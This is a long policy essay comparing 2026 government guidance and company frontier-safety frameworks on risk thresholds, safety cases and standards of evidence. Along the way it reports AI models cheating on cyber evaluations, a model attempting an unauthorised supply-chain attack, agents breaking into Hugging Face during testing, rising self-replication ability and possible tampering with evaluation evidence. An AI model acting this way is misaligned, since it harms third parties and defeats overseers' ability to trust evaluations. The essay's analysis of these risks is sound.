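In April 2026 the group met at the Royal Society in London and turned its attention to how criminals and terrorists might use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) contains the full statement, which mentions neither safety cases nor red lines. It proposes that governments and developers jointly set thresholds for cyber ability that would trigger testing before deployment and a delayed release. A "legal compact" would make the thresholds binding. The Venice scheme did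 not state a role for developers in setting their own thresholds.

By then some frontier systems could carry out attacks that had once taken specialists weeks, and could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. This was very close to the ability that the Beijing statement had ruled out. At Oxford the scientists had wanted governments to shut down any system that crossed a red line. In London they recommended checking users' identities, monitoring for misuse, and giving defenders early access so they could repair weaknesses before wider release. They called these steps necessary but insufficient. The narrower subject in London may explain some of the change, but the advice still assumes that models with dangerous abilities will exist and that developers must manage the residual risk.

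For biology, the London signatories proposed "tiered oversight mechanisms" modelled on biosafety levels, the four grades of precaution that laboratories use for dangerous microbes. This is closer to a sliding scale than anything in the Venice statement. Authorities would evaluate high-risk systems early so that "consequential judgements are not left to developers alone", but the signatories did not say whether an authority could refuse a release. They wrote that delays to cyber-capable models would allow time to assess and fix the risks and need not be permanent, but they did not specify what evidence would end a delay.

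## Guidance from the UK and US government AI institutes

The UK government's AI Safety Institute had just begun working out what a safety case for a very capable model might contain when the scientists in Venice called for high-confidence safety cases in September 2024. The government founded the institute in November 2023 to assess the risks of advanced AI. The institute tests frontier models, often before release, and changed its name to the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

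In its August 2024 post *Safety cases at AISI*, the AI Security Institute said capability tests were enough for that year's models, because none had the skills needed to escape human control permanently. It said later models might need other kinds of argument, and that nobody could yet write a full safety case for them. The institute therefore planned a series of sketches, each working through the argument and evidence for one safety method, with guesses where the research did not yet exist.

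The institute told readers not to expect the 2024 sketches to be "high-confidence", and wrote that "most crucial details will rest on scientific debate about types and results of experiments". Every method for managing very capable systems depended on unsolved research problems. Researchers disagreed about whether such systems would try to subvert safety measures, and about whether people could supervise AI that outperformed them. Even a red team's failure to break a safeguard is good evidence only if the team was skilled and had a reason to try hard.

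### A form of argument without a pass mark

The institute offered developers a format for arguing that a model is safe, but it set no level of risk or confidence that the argument had to reach. This was reasonable in 2024, because any number would have been close to arbitrary, and companies might have treated meeting it as official approval. A published format also helps critics, who can challenge a particular claim instead of disputing in general whether a model is "safe". Developers can also adopt it quickly. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025) cites the institute's work and describes safety cases meant to show that the risk of misuse is "tolerably low".

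The weakness of this approach is that a developer can fill in the whole form and still accept a large risk. The institute also cannot announce that a company has failed, because the form sets no criteria for failing. The Ministry of Defence's standard has the same weakness, but under that standard the Duty Holder can refuse to agree.

### The cyber inability template

The programme's best-developed example is *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, November 2024), by researchers from the institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group. It sets out how a developer could argue that a model is unable to do serious harm through cyberattacks. In an inability argument like this, the developer claims that the model could not do the harm even with no safeguards, which makes this the simplest kind of argument to check.

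The top claim is that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. A complete safety case would have similar branches for other dangers, such as biological weapons, and would have to show that the combined risk is also acceptable. The developer first divides cyberattacks into novel and conventional ones. Nobody can test for an attack that hasn't been imagined, so for novel attacks the developer relies on monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the safety case, and an emergency plan for taking the model offline. Goemans and colleagues warn that this could fail because harm could arrive faster than the developer can react, or because companies have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

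For conventional attacks, the developer lists combinations of attacker, method and target. In the worked example, a "technical non-expert" wants to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer claims that the model cannot raise this person to the next tier, a "cybersecurity apprentice". The list should start with the easiest attacks, since a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

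The main evidence comes from capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden string of characters. One set of exercises tests finding flaws and another tests exploiting them. Ideally, the developer first gives the exercises to people at each skill level. The developer then runs the model in several setups, such as working alone or assisting volunteers. Suppose non-experts with a search engine solve 10% of the exercises and apprentices solve 30%. If the score stays below 30% in every setup, the developer concludes that the model cannot lift a non-expert to the apprentice's level.

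In the rest of the argument, the developer has to show that the test exercises resemble real attacks, that the evaluators did not pick ones the model happens to fail, and that they drew out its full ability. The template does scale the evidence here, but to the attacker's skill and not to the size of the harm. Limited effort may be enough where the attacker is unsophisticated, but for a sophisticated attacker the evaluators should give the model tools, retrain it on relevant data and continue until further work brings "diminishing returns". Less skilled attackers do not necessarily cause less harm, because they are more numerous and may also choose a target such as a power grid.

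Goemans and colleagues offer no rule for deciding whether the evidence is sufficient, though their template requires that decision at several points. They describe the risk limit only as "unacceptable", because they think nobody can yet reliably connect test results to a numerical limit and that a figure would suggest more rigour than exists. Choosing the limit means weighing risks against benefits, which they treat as a value judgement that somebody else has already made. Every claim in the template is either true or false, though they expect a real developer's confidence to vary. Barrett and colleagues later tried to measure confidence in an argument of this kind. Some claims are assumptions without supporting evidence, such as the claim that the developer has identified all the main ways to underestimate a model.

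In practice, the apprentice's score serves as a risk limit. If the developer found slightly better apprentices and the pass mark rose from 30% to 40%, a model that had failed might pass despite being just as dangerous. A reviewer would have to ask whether the pass mark is right, the list of attacks is long enough and the evaluators tried hard enough. Goemans and colleagues ask "How many evaluation setups are enough?" and call this sort of uncertainty "perhaps the core challenge" for AI safety cases.

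### Whether the argument still holds in 2026

A developer could hardly make this argument for the leading models of 2026. *Updates on AISI's work* reports the AI Security Institute's spring 2026 finding that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was significantly better than earlier models at simulated multi-step cyberattacks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then became the second model to complete one of these simulations from start to finish. The length of the cyber tasks that models can finish alone has been doubling every few months, and the doubling has sped up. A model that can carry out a whole simulated attack alone can very probably raise a non-expert above the level of an apprentice, so the argument fails for the easiest attack on the list.

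The tests have also become harder to interpret. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought the models of the time were "very unlikely" to be able to underperform deliberately. In July 2026 the institute reported cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. Cheating usually raises a score, which is the safer direction for an argument that a model lacks a capability, but the score then no longer measures what the evaluators intended. The institute also found that models do better with more computing power, so a low score may only reflect a limit on that power. Testing a very capable model can also cause harm. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attempted an unauthorised software supply chain attack on real people and organisations.

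The premise about loss of control has also weakened. According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), success rates on the institute's self-replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. These tests cover only some of the skills a model would need to escape control, but tests of ability alone are less reassuring than they were when the programme began.

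Inability arguments can still work for weaker models. They matter most for open-weight models, which anyone can download, because users can strip out the safeguards and the developer cannot recall the copies. But in 2026 the institute found that the leading open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. A developer who relies on this argument for an open-weight model may therefore have only a few months before it fails, and has few other arguments to use instead.

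According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, companies denied until spring 2025 that their models had dangerous abilities related to biological weapons. By August, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all said that their most powerful models might have them, which left safety depending on the safeguards.

### Evidence for safeguards against misuse

The UK institute had published advice on testing safeguards in February 2025. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for a developer:

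1. State what the safeguards must achieve, and against which attackers.
2. List the safeguards.
3. Gather evidence that they work, such as red-team results.
4. Plan to reassess them regularly, since people keep finding new ways round them.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient.

The institute wants third parties to gather or check the evidence, and sees value in outside review of the final justification. But the developer writes the requirement in step 1 and judges in step 5 whether it has met that requirement. Any scaling with harm would have to be written into the requirement. The advice is not binding. In the abstract of *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, the institute only "encourages" developers to use it.

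The institute gives the example of a requirement that safeguards "must prevent" users from carrying out malicious cyberattacks with the model. No developer could meet this literally, because the institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. It is more useful to ask how much effort an attacker needs. The institute found a fortyfold difference in the expert effort needed to get round the safeguards of two models released six months apart, at least for some kinds of request. But such figures can suddenly go out of date. In February 2026 the institute published an automated attack that works against the best-defended systems, and automation can greatly reduce the effort needed for attacks that would take experts weeks.

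In May 2025, the AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* addressed the missing pass mark by asking what thresholds developers can set on measures of a safeguard's strength "for a given risk level". *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) answers by estimating how much harm the model adds. A red team estimates how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards, and the developer combines this with tests of the model's abilities and estimates of how many attackers there are and how soon they give up.

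In a simplified example with invented numbers, 100 people a year want to carry out a biological attack, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success without the model and a 1 in 1,000 chance with it. Without safeguards, the model adds 100 × (0.001 − 0.0001) = 0.09 expected attacks a year. If the safeguards make 90 of the 100 people stop trying to use the model, it adds 0.009, or about one attack every 110 years. But if real attackers are more persistent than the red team and only 50 stop, it adds 0.045, or about one every 22 years.

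With this method, the developer can see how strong a safeguard must be to keep the risk below a chosen figure, which is the closest the UK programme has come to linking evidence to the size of a harm. The example lets the developer choose that figure. It also assumes that the developer needs a month to react to rising risk, a period described in a footnote as "an arbitrary stand-in". The method depends on estimates of how many attackers there are and how persistent they are, for which there is little data.

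### NIST's draft guidance on misuse risk

The American counterpart was the U.S. AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its successor is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The institute issued a first draft of its guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1), in July 2024 and a second draft in January 2025. "Dual-use foundation models" are large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public safety.

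The second draft has several proportionality clauses. Developers should "implement safeguards proportionate to the model's misuse risk" and protect the model from theft with security "commensurate with risk". These clauses scale the precautions to the risk, but they affect the evidence only indirectly, because developers should also have evidence that a safeguard works before they rely on it. Developers judge for themselves what is proportionate. Organisations may meet the objectives "in a manner they deem appropriate and proportionate to the risks", so a company that deems light measures proportionate has followed the text.

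The first draft was firmer:

| Subject | July 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk limit | Define a risk threshold for each type of threat | Consider the risk in the context of the organisation's "risk tolerances" |
| Red-teaming | Before concluding that misuse is unlikely, verify that a well-resourced red team cannot do it | Evaluate whether a well-resourced red team can do it |
| Safeguards | Have "reliable evidence" that they work | Have "evidence" that they work |
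| Release | Only where misuse risk is "adequately managed" | Choose "appropriate deployment strategies" based on the risk |
| If the risk is too high | Consider modifying, delaying or cancelling the release | Consider modifying or delaying it |

The first draft of the NIST guidance made a failed attack by the red team a condition for claiming safety, while the second treats it as one more piece of information. The second draft still mentions delaying a model's development if no available safeguard is enough. It also adds far more detail on how to test. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* presents this detail as a way to make the guidance more practical, after comments from more than 70 experts.

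One recommendation in both drafts comes close to a sliding standard of evidence: developers should consider a larger "margin of safety" for risks that are "more severe or less certain". In the first draft, the margin is the gap between the estimated risk and the most the organisation will tolerate. A company that tolerates a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 might accept an estimate of 1 in 20,000 for a familiar, limited harm, but insist on 1 in 1 million for a pandemic or where the estimate is shaky. Greater uncertainty then tightens the limit without anyone having to state a level of confidence. A margin protects well against an estimate that is somewhat too low, but much less well if the whole analysis is mistaken and the true risk is 1 in 100.

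The second draft makes this idea less clear by redefining the margin as the gap between the estimated risk and the actual risk after release. Developers can't know the actual risk in advance, so it is unclear how they would choose the gap.

The appendices to the second draft scale the evidence to the risk more directly. Developers can start with cheap tests and move to costly, precise ones if the results are worrying or unclear. Tests distantly related to the real danger count only where "large error is acceptable". For chemical and biological weapons, developers mainly need detailed profiles of possible attackers when a model may increase what those attackers can do. A developer could apply these rules without calculating any probability, which makes them more practical than the general clauses.

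The guidance covers only marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond the tools attackers already have. This is sensible for one model, but those tools include earlier models, so the baseline rises with each release. If ten successive models each added a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, each developer could truthfully report a small increase while the total rose by about 1 in 1,000.

The guidelines are voluntary, and NIST's *Guidelines* (2024) lists them as a second public draft, open for comment until March 2025.

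### Guidance from 2026

The American guidance of 2026 concentrates on how to test. In January CAISI released a draft on automated benchmarks, which are tests that a computer runs and scores. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as voluntary and covers choosing, running and reporting such tests. NIST's *New Report* presents a companion publication on statistical methods. In August, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), NIST proposed a method for organisations to build evaluations around their own objectives. Better tests make any standard of evidence easier to apply, but a developer who follows all this advice still has to decide what score is good enough.

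NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of government institutes that includes the British one, explicitly sets the same limit. It excludes "the interpretation of results" from its scope, along with red-team testing of safeguards. Governments that disagree about acceptable risk can probably agree more easily on how to run a test than on what should follow from it.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) comes closer to the missing limit. Its priorities for biological and chemical security include studies of how much a model helps an attacker, paired with "practical thresholds for unacceptable levels of risk". The consensus is explicitly "not a policy document". It grew out of a May 2026 meeting in Singapore and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its steering committee includes all four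 convenors of the International Dialogues on AI Safety.

Some leading safety researchers therefore still think these thresholds have yet to be worked out, two years after the Venice statement made safety cases depend on similar ones. Research can establish how much more dangerous a given model makes an attacker, but not how much danger is acceptable.

In October 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute warned in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* that progress had outpaced several practices used to manage risk, and that risks now emerge while companies are still developing a model. The cyber template covers only the decision to release one. The institute nevertheless wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". It hopes to help establish best practice that could later inform formal standards.

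The UK institute cannot impose requirements on its own. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that it has no legal power even to make companies share their models, and depends on their goodwill. In *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed what British policy lacks. The first item is a definition of the harms and acceptable risks. The others include powers of access to models, safety evidence before release, and a power to stop.

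## The Seoul commitments and the companies' own safety policies

The British government has no legal power to demand evidence from developers, so it has relied on promises. In May 2024, at a summit it hosted with South Korea in Seoul, 16 companies agreed to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They included OpenAI, Samsung, xAI and China's Zhipu.ai, and others joined later. Each company promised to publish a framework for managing the severe risks of its frontier models before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The idea came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, which proposed such policies in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published such a policy.

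### What the companies promised

The companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. They also agreed to explain how they chose the thresholds and to give examples of intolerable situations. Once a model reaches a threshold, its developer may continue only if it judges that the residual risk would stay below that threshold. If no safeguards can keep the risk below it, the company must "not develop or deploy a model or system at all", as quoted in the UK government's press release.

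The commitments therefore require each company to set its own risk limit. Home governments may offer "input" on the limit but cannot veto it. The company also judges whether it has stayed within the limit, and the text does not specify how sure it must be. Two companies with the same limit can both truthfully report that they assess the risk as below it when one is 55% sure and the other is 99% sure, although the first is far more likely to be wrong.

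The wording is also unclear about what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. A company may go ahead "only if" it assesses that the risk is low enough, which puts the burden of proof on the company. But the promise to stop altogether applies when safeguards *cannot* keep the risk down, so a company that doesn't know whether its safeguards will work could keep developing the model while it looked for better ones.

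The commitments are voluntary, but the company policies that followed have gained some legal weight. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes these policies as a foundation for laws in the EU, California and New York. The policies' requirements therefore matter beyond the companies that wrote them.

### How Anthropic treated doubt before 2026

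Anthropic published the first of these policies, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy defined an ascending series of "AI Safety Levels" (ASLs), loosely modelled on biosafety levels, with safeguards for each. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

Under the early policy, Anthropic was also supposed to design its tests to give warning well before a model became dangerous, with a buffer of six times the "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for improvements in training methods. In October 2024 Anthropic (2026) reported on its policy page that its tests in one area had not been explicitly designed to establish that buffer, and that current techniques could not predict it confidently. Some tests had also omitted basic methods of drawing out a model's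 abilities, such as letting it reason step by step. Anthropic thought the resulting risk was minimal. It replaced the sixfold buffer with informal estimates of how further progress would affect the results.

The October 2024 version also replaced fixed tests with an "affirmative case" that a model was far enough from each capability threshold, because a prescribed list of tests might miss a new danger. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force in May 2025 allowed deployment if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, or if Anthropic had added the stricter ASL-3 safeguards and checked that the model did not need more.

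Under this rule, inconclusive evidence counted against the developer. That month Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would give real help to someone making a chemical or biological weapon, though it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold. Doubt alone triggered a burdensome precaution, as it should under a well-designed proportionality clause. But Anthropic still decided what "sufficiently far" meant, and the rule works only if stricter safeguards are available when the doubt arises.

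Under its policy at the time, Anthropic would have had to write an affirmative case once a model crossed the threshold for automating AI research. The case had to identify the main risks from the model pursuing harmful goals of its own and explain how Anthropic had reduced them. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on judgements more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, and replaced the whole policy two weeks later.

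### What replaced the promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, no longer contains the unilateral commitment to pause. Anthropic explains that it had promised to reduce its own models' risk to an acceptable level whatever other companies did, although the danger to society depends on all of them. It argues that if one developer paused while careless rivals continued, the rivals would set the pace of development and the careful company would lose its influence. It acknowledges that "this situation has not yet arisen" but wants to prepare for it.

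The new policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It publishes goals for improving its safeguards in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, and these are "not hard commitments". Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, which has to explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. It still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which are those that cross the threshold for automating AI research:

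- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop such a model. It then delays until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong arguments of that kind. It then delays until its own precautions match theirs.

In both situations, the duty to delay depends on evidence about competitors. Neither promise applies if Anthropic is unsure what its rivals are doing, as it expects to be in many cases. Neither applies when a single careless rival is close behind, either. Anthropic thinks pausing alone would do the least good in that situation, but commercial pressure may also be highest then.

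The industry recommendations have the most developed sliding standard in the three policies. They require a developer to make a "strong argument" for safety, and the argument has to cover more as models improve. If a model could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, the developer should argue that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. If the model could replace the rare experts needed to design new weapons, the argument must also cover well-funded teams.

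While sabotage by the AI itself is only a plausible danger, the argument "may initially be relatively simple" and rest on the model's limited abilities. When the danger is harder to dismiss, the developer should add monitoring, restrictions inside the company and evidence about how the model tends to behave. Once AI can automate AI research, Anthropic recommends "very high evidentiary standards", including a careful analysis of whether AI systems have tampered with the evidence. Counting tests cannot address this problem, because a capable model might help produce the results that people use to judge it.

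The recommendations tighten both the safeguards and the evidence required, but Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its own plans for the most capable models are mainly practical measures, such as recording all critical development work, improving security research and systematically examining its models' behaviour. Anthropic also makes its own evidence requirements stricter in one respect. If a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that an outside researcher would need to assess the risk, an independent evaluator must see the private version and publish a review.

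The reviewers can criticise a report but cannot block a release. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the "ultimate determination" of whether the assessment is adequate. If their case depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are just as risky, they also need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board.

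### Anthropic's policy in use

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is structured much like a safety case. Its section on misalignment, the risk that models pursue goals nobody intended, makes eight claims with supporting arguments. Anthropic grades the claims in words. For example, it is "very unlikely" that the models have a severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has failed to notice. If they do, catastrophic harm is "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

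Readers can attach very different numbers to those words. If "very unlikely" means 5% and "somewhat likely" means 60%, the chance that the misalignment exists and the safeguards fail to contain it is 0.05 × 0.4, or 1 in 50. If the phrases mean 1% and 75%, it is 0.01 × 0.25, or 1 in 400. Two people could therefore accept every claim in the argument and disagree eightfold about this chance. Both figures overstate the chance of catastrophe, because the model would also need to be able to do serious harm in secret, which Anthropic considers unlikely.

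METR reviewed the misalignment section in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. But outsiders can take less assurance from a favourable review when the company has a right of veto, because they would not normally see an unfavourable one.

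METR had more access for a later review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), and could at least disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold for automating AI research.

That threshold shows how much depends on the burden of proof. One way to cross it is for AI progress to be twice as fast as it would be without significant help from AI, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase. Anthropic reported a speedup of less than a factor of two. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private report's figures. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking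 that the models had not crossed the threshold by July.

To stay under the lighter rules in the 2024 policy, Anthropic had to show that its models were sufficiently far from a threshold. It could hardly have done that with an estimate of 1.97 against a limit of 2. Under the current policy, the threshold counts as met if "we determine" that it is, so the company now needs evidence to move to the stricter rules.

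On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had made that determination. It based the decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. It makes sense to allow this because benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them, and Anthropic admitted in the same filing that it had previously failed to recognise a significant acceleration until after it had happened. But as Zinner points out, outsiders cannot check a forecast that the company keeps private. In the filing, Anthropic did not identify the future models or say how much acceleration it expected.

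Anthropic then slowed down, though no rule clearly required it to. On 30 November, Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, also reported a training delay. The policy leaves Anthropic free to pause in situations beyond the two it lists, but it sets no test for ending such a pause. Announcing the decision in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and argued for slowing down enough to build AI safely.

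### OpenAI's test of its safeguards

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks AI capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. This definition sets how large a harm must be to count as severe, but not what probability of such harm OpenAI would accept.

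Each kind of ability has two levels. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, while one at the Critical level could open new ones. In cybersecurity, a Critical model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI's staff set out the evidence in two reports. The Capabilities Report covers what the model can do. Staff start with automated tests and can follow up with "deep dives", such as trials involving outside experts, when they need stronger evidence. The Safeguards Report describes how the model could cause severe harm, which safeguards would prevent it and how well they work. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI employees, reviews both reports and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone they appoint, then decides whether to go ahead and accepts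 any residual risk. The board can reverse that decision.

The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. "Minimize" usually means to make as small as possible, but "sufficiently" lets the company stop earlier, and the framework gives no figure for when. It also doesn't require any particular confidence that the safeguards have achieved this. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described the April 2025 version as having "stronger requirements" for what the phrase means in practice. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted the same month, found almost nothing on the "level of assurance" in the sections on safeguards and concluded that the document "isn't much of a commitment". That is right about the standard of evidence, but the framework does commit OpenAI to a procedure, with written reports and named people responsible for the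 decision.

The main difference between High and Critical is that OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying a High model, but must also have them while developing a Critical one, since such a model could do harm from inside the company. The test of adequacy is the same at both levels, so a developer with a far more dangerous model does not formally have to be any surer that its safeguards work. The April 2025 framework did not describe Critical safeguards, but it required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified them.

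In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be Critical in cybersecurity. The company described new work to secure its research systems, monitor its models' reasoning and align the models. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the monitoring added about 20% to computing costs. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold and set out the safeguards for releasing it.

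OpenAI deserves some credit for acting on preliminary evidence, before it was certain that the model was Critical. But it was working out what Critical safeguards should be, and rewriting the framework, when it already had a valuable model that needed them. A company in that position has an obvious reason to choose a standard it can meet soon. A standard written two years earlier would have been less well informed, but nobody could have tailored it to Astra.

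### Google DeepMind's safety cases

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, applies to models from Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory. It is based on Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose severe risks without additional safeguards. "Early warning" evaluations are meant to detect when a model is approaching one of these levels.

Of the three companies, Google DeepMind makes the most formal use of safety cases. Under its framework as revised in February 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025), if a model reaches a critical level for misuse, staff develop safeguards and write a safety case to show that they have reduced the risks to an "acceptable level". Before the model becomes generally available, the "appropriate corporate governance body" must examine this argument and approve it. Staff keep reviewing the safety case after release.

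In September 2025 Google DeepMind extended safety case reviews to large internal deployments of models that reach its critical levels for AI research. Rules that apply only at release miss these deployments, even though a model that speeds up AI research can have large effects before any customer uses it. In the same announcement, the company says its framework addresses risks "in proportion to their severity", with the most rigorous governance and safeguards for the most critical threats (Google DeepMind, 2025).

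A model that reaches a critical level needs stronger safeguards and a structured argument that they are enough, while a model below that level gets routine evaluations and ordinary precautions. This resembles the single step in the Venice scheme, though the Venice scientists wanted a "high-confidence" safety case and Google DeepMind specifies no level of confidence. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added "Tracked Capability Levels" in some areas, which may make the step less abrupt.

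The decision-maker at Google DeepMind is harder to identify than at Anthropic or OpenAI, because a "corporate governance body" could be a committee of safety researchers or a group of executives responsible for the product. An analysis of the latest version, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the new capability levels and stronger security but found the governance section thin and outside accountability limited. Buhl and colleagues separated the roles of writing a safety case, reviewing it and acting on it, but at Google DeepMind company employees fill all three.

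| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | A "strong argument" for safety, as an industry recommendation; its own reports weigh risks against benefits | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | A safety case shows that risk is at an "acceptable level" |
| Decision-maker | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or appointee, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | The "appropriate corporate governance body" |
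| What tightens at a higher level | Safeguards and evidence in the recommendations; mostly safeguards in its own plans | Safeguards, which must also cover development | Safeguards and evidence |

### How twelve frameworks scored

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared twelve companies' frameworks with established practice in safety-critical industries. They scored each framework on 65 criteria in four groups: how the company identifies risks, how it analyses and evaluates them, how it reduces them, and how it governs the process.

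The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices in the twelve documents would have scored 52%. A low-scoring company could therefore improve greatly by copying what its competitors have published. The remaining 48% would require practices that none of the companies had written down.

Almost none of the companies set numerical limits on the risk they would tolerate, specified the capabilities at which they would pause development, or searched systematically for risks that nobody had yet identified. On a demanding reading, the first two omissions fall short of what the companies promised in Seoul, because a threshold for intolerable risk is of little use if nobody can tell when a model has reached it.

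The study scored the companies' written frameworks, and a company may behave better or worse than its framework suggests. The criteria come from industries with long accident records, where numerical limits are easier to apply. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since revised their frameworks, so the scores do not describe the current versions. Anthropic's 2026 policy still has no numerical risk limit, and it weakens the earlier commitment to pause.

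The wording of the current policies leaves much to the companies' discretion. Anthropic will delay development "as needed", OpenAI's safeguards must be sufficient, and Google DeepMind's risks must be acceptable. Any rule that covers unfamiliar technology has to use words like these. Courts apply similar ones every day, but they are independent of the parties, whereas each of these companies interprets its own promise.

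### Whether the policies assume too much

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), have a more basic objection to policies of this kind. *What AI Evaluations for Preventing Catastrophic Risks Can and Cannot Do* argues that tests can establish a minimum for a model's abilities but not a maximum, because a model that fails a task might still succeed with better prompting, more computing power or new tools. Barnett and Thiergart also think that tests cannot reliably predict what future models will do or robustly assess the danger from autonomous systems.

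A developer who treats a model as safe because it scored below a threshold therefore relies on assumptions like those in the UK institute's cyber template, for example that the evaluators drew out the model's full ability. In a companion paper, *Declare and Justify* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart argue that many such assumptions cannot currently be justified well. They propose requiring developers to state these assumptions openly and halting development if the justification is inadequate. By this reasoning, a company that goes ahead under its own policy is claiming more confidence than its evidence supports.

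Anthropic's experience supports part of this argument. Its early tests missed basic ways of drawing out a model's abilities, it found it increasingly hard to rule out that a model had crossed one threshold, and it recognised only afterwards that its own research had accelerated. The argument is weaker against the rule that Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4, which required safeguards because Anthropic could not rule the danger out and did not require anyone to know the model's maximum ability. But Anthropic then had to be confident in the safeguards, which raises the same problem as testing the model, because a better attacker might break a safeguard that a red team could not.

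Nobody can prove the upper limit of any model's abilities, but this matters more for models close to a danger threshold. A weak model would still be far from dangerous even if its developer had badly underestimated it, whereas a small error could hide the fact that a stronger model has crossed the threshold. This is a strong reason to require more confidence from developers of more capable models, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not explicitly do so.

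The companies have reasons for keeping their discretion. Anthropic found that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them in advance, and that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious. It also came to think that lists of required safeguards for future models were "overly rigid". Its experience with the sixfold buffer supports this view, because it committed to that margin before anyone knew how to measure it.

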